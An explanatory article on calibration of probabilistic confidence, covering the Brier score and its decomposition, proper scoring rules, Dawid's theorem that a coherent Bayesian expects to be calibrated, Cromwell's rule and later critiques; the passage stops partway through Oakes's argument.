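# Calibration of confidence in Bayesian reasoners and learned systems

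## What it means for confidence to be calibrated

Calibration is the agreement between how sure a forecaster is and how often the forecaster is right. The idea was first developed in weather forecasting, and economists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists now use it too. The forecaster can be anything that puts a number on its own certainty, whether a person, a Bayesian reasoner (one that holds its beliefs as probabilities and revises them by a fixed rule), or a learned system such as a neural network, whose probabilities come from training on examples. A forecaster's confidence is the probability it assigns to a claim, or to its own answer being correct.

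A forecaster who gives a probability of rain each evening for the next day is calibrated if it rains on about 80 percent of the days with an 80 percent forecast, about 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast, and so on for every other probability given. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) describes this check as looking back over a series of forecasts to see whether event frequencies match the stated probabilities.

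Real forecasters are often miscalibrated. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 rain forecasts from the US Weather Bureau. It rained 7 percent of the time when the forecast was below 20 percent, and only half the time when it was 80 percent or higher. For the three groups in between, the rates were 10, 29 and 40 percent. The forecaster had ranked the occasions sensibly, but most of the probabilities were much too high.

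For a system that answers questions, "correct" takes the place of "rain". Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, state the condition in a form equivalent to this:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

The vertical bar means "given that". The left side is the share of correct answers among those with confidence p, and the condition is that this share equals p. Of 100 answers at confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. Guo and colleagues note that no practical system meets the condition perfectly. The left side also can't be computed exactly from a finite sample, because confidence varies continuously and answers rarely share the same value. Researchers therefore group answers of similar confidence and usually summarize the gaps between confidence and accuracy with the expected calibration error (ECE).

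The probability in the formula is taken over a whole population of questions and answers, so a single forecast is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated. A dry day after an 80 percent forecast of rain is consistent with calibration, because a fifth of such days should be dry. One day's outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was exactly 0 or 100 percent. Calibration also cannot be judged from the forecasts alone. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call it a joint property of the forecasts and the events, and contrast it with sharpness, the concentration of the forecasts, which can be seen before any outcome is known.

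Calibration depends on which questions are counted, so a claim that a system is calibrated is incomplete unless it specifies them. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain on 100 days, half in summer and half in winter, and it rains on 30 of the summer days and 40 of the winter days. The forecaster is calibrated over all 100 days. But it rained on 60 percent of the summer days and 80 percent of the winter days, so the forecaster is miscalibrated for someone who uses the forecasts only in summer.

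### Prior, posterior and Bayes' rule

The definition applies however the forecaster arrives at a number. The Bayesian method has the most developed theory. A Bayesian begins with a prior, the probabilities it holds before seeing a piece of evidence, and ends with a posterior, the probabilities it holds afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the step between them as zeroing and rescaling. The Bayesian sets the probability of every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then scales up the remaining probabilities by a common factor until they sum to 1.

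Suppose it rains in some town on 20 days out of 100, and a barometer falls on the evening before 18 of the 20 rainy days and 12 of the 80 dry ones. The forecaster's prior for rain tomorrow is 20 percent. If the barometer falls tonight, that rules out the 70 days not preceded by a fall. Of the 30 that remain, 18 are rainy, so the posterior is 18/30, or 60 percent. If the barometer does not fall, the posterior is 2/70, or about 3 percent, because only 2 of those 70 days are rainy.

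Bayes' rule is the same calculation written with probabilities:

P(rain | fall) = P(rain) × P(fall | rain) / P(fall) = 0.2 × 0.9 / 0.3 = 0.6.

Statisticians call P(fall | rain) the likelihood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem*, it expresses how strongly the hypothesis predicts the evidence.

Because the forecaster in this town has the frequencies right, the forecasts are calibrated, and it does rain after 60 percent of the falls. (The statistician Philip Dawid proved a much more general result of this kind in 1982.) If the forecaster instead had a wrong prior, believing that it rains every second day, the same rule would give 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.15), or about 86 percent, while rain would still follow only 60 percent of the falls. The forecaster's probabilities would then be miscalibrated, even though the arithmetic is correct and the probabilities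 are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability.

### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

A calibrated forecaster can also be nearly useless. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) gives the example of a place where it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. One forecaster says 100 percent on odd days and 0 percent on even days. Another says 50 percent every day. Both are calibrated, because it rains on all of the 100 percent days, none of the 0 percent days, and half of the 50 percent days. But only the first forecaster helps anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

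The alternating forecaster has discrimination, the ability to separate cases by how they turn out. For a system that answers questions, discrimination is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the particular numbers it uses. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

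Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, which is different from both calibration and discrimination. A system that gets 95 out of 100 questions right but reports complete certainty in every answer is accurate and miscalibrated. If a system gets 60 right and reports 60 percent confidence every time, it is calibrated but not very accurate, and it has no discrimination because it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence.

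To compare forecasters with a single number, meteorologists use the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. The alternating forecaster is off by nothing on any day and scores 0. The forecaster who always says 50 percent is off by 0.5 every day, wet or dry, and 0.5 squared is 0.25. (Brier originally added up the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain" together, which doubles every figure and gives a scale from 0 to 2.)

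Foster and Hart also mention a cautious forecaster who says 75 percent on odd days and 25 percent on even days. This forecaster is miscalibrated, since it rains on all the 75 percent days and none of the 25 percent days. But the error is only 0.25 each day, so the score is 0.0625, a quarter of the calibrated 50 percent forecaster's score.

The reason becomes clear once the score is split into parts. A derivation in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the standard form:

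Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the event's frequency on the days given that probability. Discrimination is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall frequency. Uncertainty is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus that frequency, here 0.5 × 0.5, and no forecaster can change it.

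| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 percent in turn | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 75 and 25 percent in turn | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Always 50 percent | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The cautious forecaster's error is easy to correct, at least in hindsight, by reading every 75 as 100 and every 25 as 0. No such relabelling helps the forecaster who always says 50, because rainy and dry days get the same forecast. Foster and Hart conclude that experts should be tested by the Brier score and not by calibration alone. Another reason they give is that Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can follow a procedure that guarantees calibration whatever the weather does, and so can pass a calibration test without knowing anything about weather. Foster and Hart still consider calibration a useful property of forecasts,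 but not evidence of expertise.

In real forecasts too, miscalibration can outweigh discrimination. Dimitriadis and colleagues scored several methods of predicting rain a day ahead in Niamey, Niger, over 86 days in the summer of 2016. The ensemble system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which they describe as world-leading, scored 0.266. A forecaster who announced the season's overall rain frequency every day would have scored 0.244, the uncertainty term. The ensemble did worse than this constant forecast because its miscalibration (0.066) exceeded its discrimination (0.044). A reference forecast based on climatology had lower discrimination (0.032) but a better score, 0.234. A simple statistical model did best on both calibration and discrimination and scored 0.206. One season is a small sample, and nobody knows the season's overall frequency in advance, so this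 is weak evidence about the ensemble in general.

Better calibration can also come with worse predictions. In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) re-examined a method for correcting the confidence of image classifiers that earlier work had ranked best because it left the smallest calibration error. On average across seven classifiers tested on a standard set of images, the method cut miscalibration to about a seventh of its original level, but it more than doubled the Brier score and raised the share of misclassified images from 5 to 11 percent.

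### Why the Brier score is proper

Brier worried that a badly chosen score can lead a forecaster to "forecast something other than what he thinks will occur", because it may be easier to work out which forecast will score well than to work out the weather. A proper scoring rule removes this incentive. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines it as a penalty whose expected value, calculated from the forecaster's own beliefs, is lowest when the forecaster reports those beliefs. If every other report has a strictly higher expected penalty, the rule is strictly proper.

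The Brier score is strictly proper, and a line of algebra proves it. Let the forecaster believe that rain has probability q, and let it announce p. It expects a penalty of (1 − p)² with probability q and of p² with probability 1 − q:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q, reports p, and is penalized by the squared error of the report. The expected penalty, given that belief, is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The report affects only the first term, which is smallest, at zero, only when p = q. A forecaster whose belief is 70 percent therefore has an expected penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70 percent, 0.25 for reporting 50 percent, and 0.30 for reporting 100 percent.

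Plausible alternatives fail this test, including the linear score, which equals the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. A forecaster who believes an event is 70 percent likely would score 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average by reporting 70 percent, but 0.70 on average by reporting 100 percent. Gneiting and Raftery list the linear score as improper despite its intuitive appeal.

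A score for calibration alone is also improper, at least over a short run. *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (Seidenfeld, 1985) argues that it leads forecasters to hedge by reporting the more predictable frequency of a larger class of cases. For example, a forecaster might believe that the chance of rain is 20 percent on ten days and 80 percent on ten others, all independent. If it reports those beliefs, the days form two groups of ten, and chance alone produces an expected squared gap of 0.2 × 0.8 / 10, or 0.016, between each group's forecast and its actual frequency of rain. If it instead reports 50 percent on all twenty days, they form a single group whose frequency varies less, and the expected squared gap falls to 0.008. The forecaster has halved its expected calibration penalty by ignoring what it knows about the separate days. Under the Brier score, the same change raises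 the expected penalty from 0.16 to 0.25.

### Felt certainty, reported confidence and actual accuracy

Talk of honesty assumes that a forecaster can hold one probability and announce another. We therefore need to distinguish three quantities that can differ. Felt certainty is the internal signal of how sure a person or model is, whether or not that signal is consciously experienced. Reported confidence is the probability the person or model states. Actual accuracy is how often claims made at that level of confidence turn out to be true. In a language model, felt certainty might be the probabilities it computes for its next words, and reported confidence might be a sentence saying it is 90 percent certain.

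A proper scoring rule gives forecasters an incentive to report the confidence they feel, but it does not make that confidence accurate. Suppose a forecaster feels 90 percent sure of rain on certain days but announces 70 percent to avoid complaints, and it rains on 60 percent of those days. The dishonest report is closer to the true frequency than the feeling is. If the forecaster starts reporting 90 percent, expecting a better Brier score, the average penalty on those days rises from 0.25 to 0.33. Honest reporting helps a listener only to the extent that the felt confidence is reliable. One can test either felt or reported confidence for calibration, but a good result for one does not show that the other is calibrated.

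Calibration matters in practice when people or machines act only on answers given with enough confidence. Guo and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic network that should hand a patient over to a doctor when its confidence is low. If a hospital accepts only diagnoses with at least 90 percent confidence, it expects at most one error in ten. If those diagnoses are right only 70 percent of the time, it gets three errors in ten, and the threshold meant to protect patients does not reveal the extra errors.

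## Why a Bayesian with the right model is calibrated

The forecaster with the barometer was calibrated because it used the correct frequencies. Any Bayesian whose prior and likelihood match how cases arise is calibrated for the same reason. Among all the cases in which it assigns a claim a posterior probability of p, the claim is true in a fraction p.

The proof is short. Suppose a claim H is true as often as the prior implies, and the evidence then turns up as often as the likelihood implies. Let e be one possible body of evidence. The Bayesian's posterior after seeing e is

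P(H | e) = P(H and e) / P(e).

Since the model is right, both probabilities on the right-hand side are also long-run frequencies. Out of N cases, about N × P(e) produce the evidence e, and H is true in about N × P(H and e) of those. The posterior therefore equals the share of cases with evidence e in which H is true. Several bodies of evidence may lead to the same posterior p. In each of these groups a share p of the claims are true, so the share is still p when we pool the groups:

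P(H | posterior = p) = Σ P(e) P(H | e) / Σ P(e) = p Σ P(e) / Σ P(e) = p,

where each sum runs over all e for which P(H | e) = p. This is the condition for calibration, with the posterior as the confidence.

### A box of coins

Suppose a box holds a large number of coins that look alike. Half of them land heads 80 percent of the time, and the other half land heads 20 percent of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it, and it lands heads. A Bayesian who knows what is in the box has a prior of 0.5 for each kind of coin, so its posterior for an 80 percent coin is

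0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The next toss lands heads with probability 0.8 if this is an 80 percent coin and 0.2 if it is not. The Bayesian assigns these two cases probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so the forecast for heads is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

We can check this by counting. In 1,000 draws, about 500 coins are of each kind. About 400 of the 80 percent coins and 100 of the 20 percent coins land heads on the first flip.

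| First toss | Draws | 80 percent coins among them | Heads on the second toss | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 500 | 400 | 320 + 20 = 340 | 0.68 |
| Tails | 500 | 100 | 80 + 80 = 160 | 0.32 |

Of the 500 draws that start with a head, 340 have a second head, which is 68 percent. The third toss illustrates the pooling step. The Bayesian's forecast returns to 0.5 after either a head then a tail or a tail then a head. Each sequence occurs in about 160 draws, and of the 320 draws together, 160 have a head on the third toss.

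No coin in the box lands heads 68 percent of the time. The forecast is too low for the 400 coins of one kind and much too high for the 100 of the other. It is calibrated over the mixture of coins that landed heads on the first flip, and the Bayesian has no further information to tell them apart. As with the barometer, a wrong prior would make the forecasts miscalibrated.

### Calibration on average over the prior

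The identity also holds when the unknown is a quantity that can take any value in a range. Campbell and Gustafson (2022), in *Bayes factors and posterior estimation*, simulated a million coins. About half were fair, and the rest had a chance of heads picked at random between 0 and 1. They tossed each coin ten times, and 148,022 of them showed exactly four heads. A Bayesian who knows how the simulation works estimates the chance of heads for such a coin at 0.474, which was also the average of the true chances. The raw frequency, 0.4, was too low, and so was the estimate of a Bayesian who leaves out the possibility of a fair coin, 0.417.

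Campbell and Gustafson also checked credible intervals, which are ranges that contain the unknown quantity with a given posterior probability. For four heads, the 95 percent interval ran from 0.227 to 0.616. It contained the true chance for 140,459 of the 148,022 coins, or 95 percent. The Bayesian who left out the fair coins had a wider interval, which contained the true chance 98 percent of the time. Campbell and Gustafson note that calibration in this sense arises only when the prior is the process that generates the data.

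Credible intervals that are calibrated on average over the prior can still contain some true values much more often than others. Suppose an unknown quantity has a normal prior (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a measurement of it has a normal error with standard deviation 1. After a measurement y, the posterior is normal with mean y/2 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, so the 95 percent credible interval is y/2 plus or minus 1.39. If the true value is 0, the interval contains it in 99 percent of repeated measurements. This falls to 78 percent if the true value is 2 and 41 percent if it is 3, because the prior pulls the estimate towards 0. Values as large as 2 or 3 are rare under the prior, and averaged over the prior, the interval contains the true value exactly 95 percent of the time.

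*Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach* calls this result the average coverage theorem. It also holds with several unknown quantities, provided the average runs over all of them. Many statisticians want an interval to meet a stronger requirement, that it contain the truth 95 percent of the time whatever the true value is. Credible intervals generally do not meet it, as *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out.

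The difference matters to anyone testing Bayesian software. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) uses the same normal model to explain why a test with one fixed true value can mislead. If the true value is 0 and the measurement is 2.1, which is unusual but possible, the correct 80 percent interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.0 and misses the truth. A program that mistakenly sets both variances to 10 instead of 1 gives an interval from about −1.8 to 3.9, which contains the truth, so the faulty program looks better than the correct one in this test.

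Talts and colleagues instead draw a new true value from the prior in every round, simulate data from it, run the software, and record where the true value ranks among the software's posterior samples. If the software is correct, every rank is equally likely. If its posteriors are too narrow, the true value ranks at the extremes too often. Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate posterior recalibration*, tried this on a posterior they had deliberately shrunk to a third of its proper width. They detected the error from the simulations and estimated that the posterior needed widening by a factor of about 3.1, close to the correct 3. A program that passes has computed the posterior correctly for the model it was given, but Talts and colleagues say explicitly that their test doesn't guarantee that the model fits the world.

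Cai and colleagues also considered drawing the simulated true values from the posterior for the data at hand, which would focus the test on the values that matter for the problem. Except in extreme cases, even exact Bayesian inference is not calibrated on average over those draws.

In some problems, it is unclear what population the prior averages over. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous Cyan gives the example of a physicist measuring Avogadro's number, which has only one true value. If a billion scientists repeated the experiment, each with their own prior, their posteriors would be calibrated as a group if their priors already were. Their posteriors would also be calibrated if they all used a "matching" prior, but such priors exist only in a few cases. The coin box avoids this difficulty because it contains an actual population of coins. Weather forecasting falls in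 between, because there are many days to forecast but only one history of the weather.

### Dawid's theorem for a single sequence

On a single sequence, a Bayesian's calibration depends heavily on whether it learns as it goes. Suppose one coin is drawn from the box and tossed 1,000 times. A Bayesian that must forecast every toss in advance gives heads a probability of 0.5 each time, which is correct given what it knows. But the coin will land heads about 800 times or about 200 times, so the forecasts are almost certain to be badly miscalibrated on this run, even though they balance out over many draws from the box. If the Bayesian sees each toss before forecasting the next, it soon learns which kind of coin it has. After eight heads in ten tosses, the odds are 4,096 to 1 that it is an 80 percent coin, and the forecast for the next toss is 0.7999.

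Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, studied forecasts with this kind of feedback. Every evening the forecaster gives a probability for some event on the following day, using everything it has learned so far, including the results of its earlier forecasts. The forecaster is coherent, meaning that it derives every forecast from a single probability distribution Π over all possible histories, conditioned on the history so far. Dawid assumes nothing else about Π. The days don't have to be independent or alike, and the theorem doesn't use any "true" chance of the event.

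Even so, this is a lot to require of a person. In a comment published with the paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane objected that such a forecaster would have to remember everything relevant and decide in advance how to react to any data or new meteorological theory that might come along.

To test the forecasts, someone picks a set of days and compares the share of those days on which the event happened with the average forecast for them. The tester may pick the days by any rule that uses only what the forecaster knows the evening before each day. Dawid calls such a selection admissible. The set could be every day, every Monday, all days with a forecast near 30 percent, or all days that follow a wet day. The rule can also change along the way, for example to concentrate on whatever kind of day the forecaster has got wrong so far. The tester cannot pick days because they turned out dry, since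 the share of rainy days in that set would be zero whatever the forecasts were.

Let n be the number of days in the test set so far, pₙ the share of them on which the event happened, and fₙ the average forecast for them. Dawid's theorem is as follows:

For any admissible selection, with probability 1 under Π, if n grows without limit then pₙ − fₙ tends to 0.

Ordinary calibration is a special case of the theorem. If the test set contains the days with forecasts between 29 and 31 percent, then fₙ lies in that range, and in the long run the share of rainy days must get arbitrarily close to fₙ. The theorem also covers intervals. Suppose that each day the forecaster announces a 75 percent credible interval for the next day's maximum temperature in Denver. The forecast probability that the temperature falls inside the interval is always 0.75, so the forecaster must expect 75 percent of its intervals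 to contain the temperature, whether we count all days or only Mondays.

The free choice of test set matters because people act on some forecasts and not on others. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, calls predictions calibrated on a finite set of events if they add up to the number of events that happen. As in Dawid's test set, the predictions need not be equal. Höltgen proves that if predictions are calibrated on every group of events with equal stakes, a person's expected payoffs add up to the total payoff that person actually gets. A farmer for whom rain matters only at harvest therefore needs forecasts that are calibrated on harvest days.

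### The proof

Y is 1 if it rains on a given day and 0 if it does not, and q is the forecast from the evening before. The forecast error is Y − q.

Each error has an expected value of zero. The forecaster gives rain a probability of q, so it expects an error of 1 − q with probability q and an error of −q with probability 1 − q, and q(1 − q) − (1 − q)q = 0. This is true whatever happened on earlier days, because q already takes them into account. It is also true on the selected days, because the tester picks each day before its outcome is available. The proof would fail if the tester's rule could look ahead, because it could then select only dry days, when every error is −q.

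Dawid next adds up the errors on the selected days with shrinking weights. Let e₁ be the error on the first selected day, e₂ the error on the second, and so on:

Uₙ = e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3 + … + eₙ/n.

Each new term has an expected value of zero given the past, so the running total is a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value, given everything so far, is its present value. The usual example is a gambler's fortune in a fair game. The gambler can vary the stakes and sit out rounds, but the expected gain remains zero as long as each choice comes before the result. In the proof, the forecaster's own odds make the game fair, and the tester chooses which rounds to play.

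The total also has a limited spread. The variance of a single error is q(1 − q), which is never more than 1/4. The terms of the sum are uncorrelated, so their variances add up, and the variance of Uₙ is at most

¼ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = ¼ × π²/6 = π²/24, or about 0.41,

however long the forecasts go on. (Here π is the ordinary 3.14159.) By the martingale convergence theorem, a martingale with bounded variance settles down to a finite limit with probability 1.

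If the weighted sum converges, the plain average of the errors must go to zero. This is Kronecker's lemma. To see why it is plausible, suppose the average error stayed near 0.1. The weighted sum would then grow roughly like 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which increases without limit, so it could not converge. The average error on the selected days is pₙ − fₙ, so this difference goes to zero, which proves the theorem.

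By the same argument, Dawid finds that the gap shrinks almost as quickly as 1/√n. For a test set of 100 days, the standard deviation of the gap under the forecaster's own probabilities is at most 5 percentage points, and for 10,000 days it is at most half a point. The proof also works for outcomes other than 0 and 1, such as tomorrow's temperature, as long as their variance has an upper limit.

### When the forecasts are calibrated in fact

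Every expected value in the proof, and the "probability 1" at the end, comes from Π, the forecaster's own distribution, and not from the actual weather. Dawid therefore proved that a coherent forecaster is certain it will be calibrated in the long run, not that it will be. He took this certainty as a reason to doubt coherence as a standard of rationality. According to *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024), the certainty arises because a coherent Bayesian has to be certain of its own prior over the possible sequences. Kadane mentions a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered one. That person is coherent, and is as certain of being calibrated as any meteorologist could be.

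To show that a Bayesian's forecasts will actually be calibrated, we have to assume something about how the data arise. The simplest assumption is that the Bayesian gives the true hypothesis a positive prior probability. In the earlier example of a single coin from the box, with feedback after every toss, Π is an equal mixture of two distributions, one for each kind of coin. If the forecasts had even a 1 percent chance of ending up miscalibrated with an 80 percent coin, Π would give miscalibration a probability of at least 0.5 percent. But by the theorem, Π gives it a probability of zero. The chance must therefore be zero for an 80 percent coin, and by the same reasoning for a 20 percent coin, so the forecasts will be calibrated in the long run whichever coin is drawn.

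When there is a continuum of hypotheses, such as every possible chance of heads from 0 to 1, a smooth prior gives each single value a probability of zero, so this argument establishes calibration only for almost all values. Dawid instead assumes that the true distribution belongs to the forecaster's model class, that the prior is full (it gives every region of the class some probability), and that enough data would identify the true distribution. Under mild technical conditions, the posterior then converges to the true distribution, and the forecasts approach the true probabilities. Applying the theorem with the true distribution in place of Π shows that a forecaster who used the true probabilities from the start would be calibrated. Since the Bayesian's forecasts become arbitrarily close to those probabilities, they are calibrated too. Kalai, Lehrer and Smorodinsky prove a converse in *Calibrated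 Forecasting and Merging* (1999). They show that, for suitably matched versions of the two ideas, forecasts that pass the calibration tests must converge to the true probabilities.

Dawid illustrates the result with a forecaster who believes that a series of 0s and 1s comes from independent trials, each with the same unknown chance of a 1. The forecaster's prior for that chance is uniform, meaning that it spreads its probability evenly from 0 to 1. After r ones in n trials, the forecast for the next trial is

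(r + 1) / (n + 2).

The forecast starts at 1/2. After four 1s in ten trials it is 5/12, or 0.417, the same figure Campbell and Gustafson's second Bayesian had for its coins. As n grows, the forecast approaches the overall share of 1s. If the trials are independent with a constant chance of a 1, the model includes the true process and the forecasts are calibrated.

But these forecasts also pass the plain calibration test in many other situations. If the share of 1s converges to a limit, the forecasts converge to the same limit. Only forecasts near that limit keep occurring, and by construction they agree with the overall frequency. Dawid points out that this makes the plain test a poor check on the model, because the share of 1s fails to converge only for pathological processes.

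Suppose the series is a Markov chain in which the chance of a 1 is 80 percent after a 1 and 20 percent after a 0. Over a long run, half the outcomes are 1s and the forecasts approach 0.5. Of 10,000 outcomes, about 5,000 are 1s, so the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated. A test of only the days after a 1 is admissible, since the forecaster already knows the previous outcome. There are about 5,000 such days, and a 1 occurs on about 4,000 of them, while the forecasts imply 2,500. This error doesn't show up in the full set of days because the forecasts that are too low after a 1 cancel those that are too high after a 0.

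Such a failure counts against the assumption of independent trials, but not against Bayesian updating itself. If a forecaster's model lets the chance of a 1 depend on the previous day's outcome, with a uniform prior for each of the two chances, the forecaster applies the same formula separately to days after a 1 and days after a 0. Its forecasts approach 0.8 and 0.2, and it passes both tests.

### A Bayesian that is calibrated on every sequence

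In one special case, recent work drops the assumption that the model contains the truth. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studies a Bayesian whose prior covers every hypothesis that a certain class of idealized computers can express and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. These computers can consult an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the output of other computers in the same class. The prior therefore covers hypotheses that take the Bayesian's own forecasts and modify them.

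The proof uses that closure. Suppose the Bayesian keeps forecasting about a 30 percent chance of rain for days on which it rains more often than that. We can then construct a rival hypothesis that copies the Bayesian's forecasts but slightly raises the ones near 30 percent. The rival would fit the data better than the Bayesian by a factor that grows without limit. But the Bayesian's forecasts come from a mixture that already includes the rival with some fixed weight, say one in a million, so the rival can never fit the data more than a million times better. This contradiction means the average error near 30 percent must go to zero. Kusum proves this for every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, whatever process produced it, as long as forecasts in the range keep occurring.

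Dawid thought it doubtful but possible that a coherent forecaster could have a guarantee of this kind against all admissible test sets. Kusum's calibration theorem covers a smaller family of tests, in which each day's weight depends only on that day's forecast and tapers off smoothly at the edges of the range. The predictor is also a theoretical construction that no ordinary computer can run.

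## Why a Bayesian can be sure of its calibration and be wrong

By Dawid's theorem, a coherent forecaster gives lasting miscalibration a probability of zero. Its forecasts can nonetheless be badly wrong.

Suppose, for example, that a forecaster is sure that every coin in the box lands heads either 80 or 20 percent of the time, but the coin on the table is fair. The forecaster gives the chance of heads on each toss after seeing all the earlier ones. Its odds in favour of an 80 percent coin are 4 to the power of the number of heads minus the number of tails. In the long run that difference is usually far from zero, so almost every forecast is close to 80 percent or close to 20 percent. The coin still lands heads half the time in both groups, so the forecasts are off by about 30 points however long the tossing goes on.

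The forecaster can't learn of the error from its record, because it has already used the whole record to make each forecast. Dawid shows that this problem is general. Suppose that every evening a forecaster names a temperature that it thinks the next day's maximum is equally likely to be above or below, and that 80 of the first 100 maxima are above the temperatures it named. Under the forecaster's own distribution, the chance of such a lopsided result was less than one in a billion. But the forecaster still thinks the probability that tomorrow's maximum will be above the temperature it names tonight is exactly one half, because it would have named a higher temperature if it thought a higher maximum was more likely than not.

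Without feedback, a coherent person can admit to being miscalibrated. For example, a quiz might ask people to guess the height of the Eiffel Tower, the freezing point of mercury and other quantities. J. M. Harrison argued in 1977 that a person who is unsure of their own calibration should not treat such guesses as independent, since the same person makes all of them. Someone who then learns that most of their guesses were too low has a coherent reason to raise the rest. By Dawid's argument, a coherent forecaster who gets feedback every day cannot admit to being miscalibrated.

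It also makes recalibration incoherent. Suppose it has rained on only 20 percent of the days for which a forecaster announced 30 percent. The obvious remedy is to announce 20 percent the next time the calculation gives 30, but the forecaster would then have two probabilities for one event. A Bayesian can normally explain this by saying that one probability came before a piece of evidence and the other after it. Here both come after the same evidence. (Someone who reads another forecaster's 30 as 20 has no such difficulty, because two people's probabilities don't have to agree.)

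### Cromwell's rule

The statistician Dennis Lindley gave the name "Cromwell's rule" to the principle that no possible event should have a probability of zero. The name recalls Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to consider that it might be mistaken. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. The forecaster in the example gave fair coins a probability of zero. If it had given them 1 percent, and split the rest equally between the other two kinds, then 20 heads in 40 tosses would have made the odds about 76 to 1 in favour of a fair coin.

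Adding fair coins to the model fixes this failure but doesn't resolve the paradox. The theorem also applies to the enlarged model, so the new forecaster is as certain of its calibration as the old one was.

Dawid explains the conflict in terms of bets. Ordinary coherence forbids only bets that are certain to lose, so a forecaster can regard as fair a bet that loses $1,000 if its forecasts stay miscalibrated forever and pays nothing otherwise. A stricter principle, from which Cromwell's rule follows, forbids any bet that can lose and cannot win. This principle needs exceptions, because a dart must land somewhere on the board even though each exact point has a probability of zero. Dawid therefore exempts events that everyone can safely ignore, such as the dart hitting one exactly specified point, and requires a positive probability for the rest. Miscalibration is too common to ignore, so a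 coherent forecaster breaks even this weaker rule. Dawid found the rule compelling and came to doubt that coherence is the right standard everywhere.

### Kadane's and Seidenfeld's replies

In his comment on Dawid's paper, Kadane accepted the theorem but not the conclusion. Coherence requires a person's beliefs to be consistent with one another, but it does not imply that they fit the weather or that anyone else should share them. Kadane also did not find the forecaster's certainty unreasonable. In his view, it amounts to believing that in the infinitely distant future one will have learned everything there is to learn about tomorrow's rain, apart from an irreducible element of chance.

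Kadane also asked which finite record should persuade a forecaster that it is miscalibrated. No finite record can determine whether a forecaster is calibrated in the limit, since a million good days can follow a thousand bad ones. And a forecaster with a complete distribution Π has already decided how to respond to every possible record, so seeing one of them seems to give it no reason to change Π. But Kadane stressed that nobody can write down a complete distribution. Any distribution people use is an approximation, and a bad record can be a sign that the approximation is poor.

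The theorem also has a finite counterpart, so the point about limits is less damaging than it looks. By a standard martingale inequality, a coherent forecaster must assign a probability of less than one in a billion billion to a gap of 5 percentage points or more between its average forecast and the share of rainy days over an admissible test set of 10,000 days. That probability can be above zero, so the forecaster can technically obey Cromwell's rule, but it is far too small for a kind of failure that happens all the time.

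Seidenfeld objected to calibration as a standard. He considered it useless in the long run, with feedback, because every coherent forecaster is almost sure of its own calibration, so the standard gives no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another. In the short run, a calibration score rewards hedging, as the example of the twenty days showed. Seidenfeld also argued that surveys of people's calibration give no basis for correcting their confidence unless the surveyor considers how the questions are connected. Suppose a person takes 100 answers from one almanac and is 80 percent sure that the almanac is genuine rather than a hoax in which every entry is false. The answers are then all right or all wrong. Neither result shows that 80 percent was the wrong confidence, but a naive correction would replace it with 100 percent or 0.

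The long-run objection is correct about what forecasters expect of themselves, but a tester can still distinguish them by their actual records. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, proved that any two sequences of forecasts calibrated on the same outcomes must agree in the long run. If one forecaster keeps giving a 70 percent chance of rain on days when another gives 40 percent, a tester can pick out just those days. The share of rainy days among them can't approach both numbers, so at least one of the forecasters isn't calibrated.

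### Weather that defeats any forecaster

In 1982 Dawid had left open whether some coherent distribution might be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, ruled this out in a single page. Oakes imagines an opponent, Nature, that knows the forecast x and sets the chance of rain accordingly:

chance of rain = x + 1/2 if x ≤ 1/2, and 1 − x if x > 1/2.

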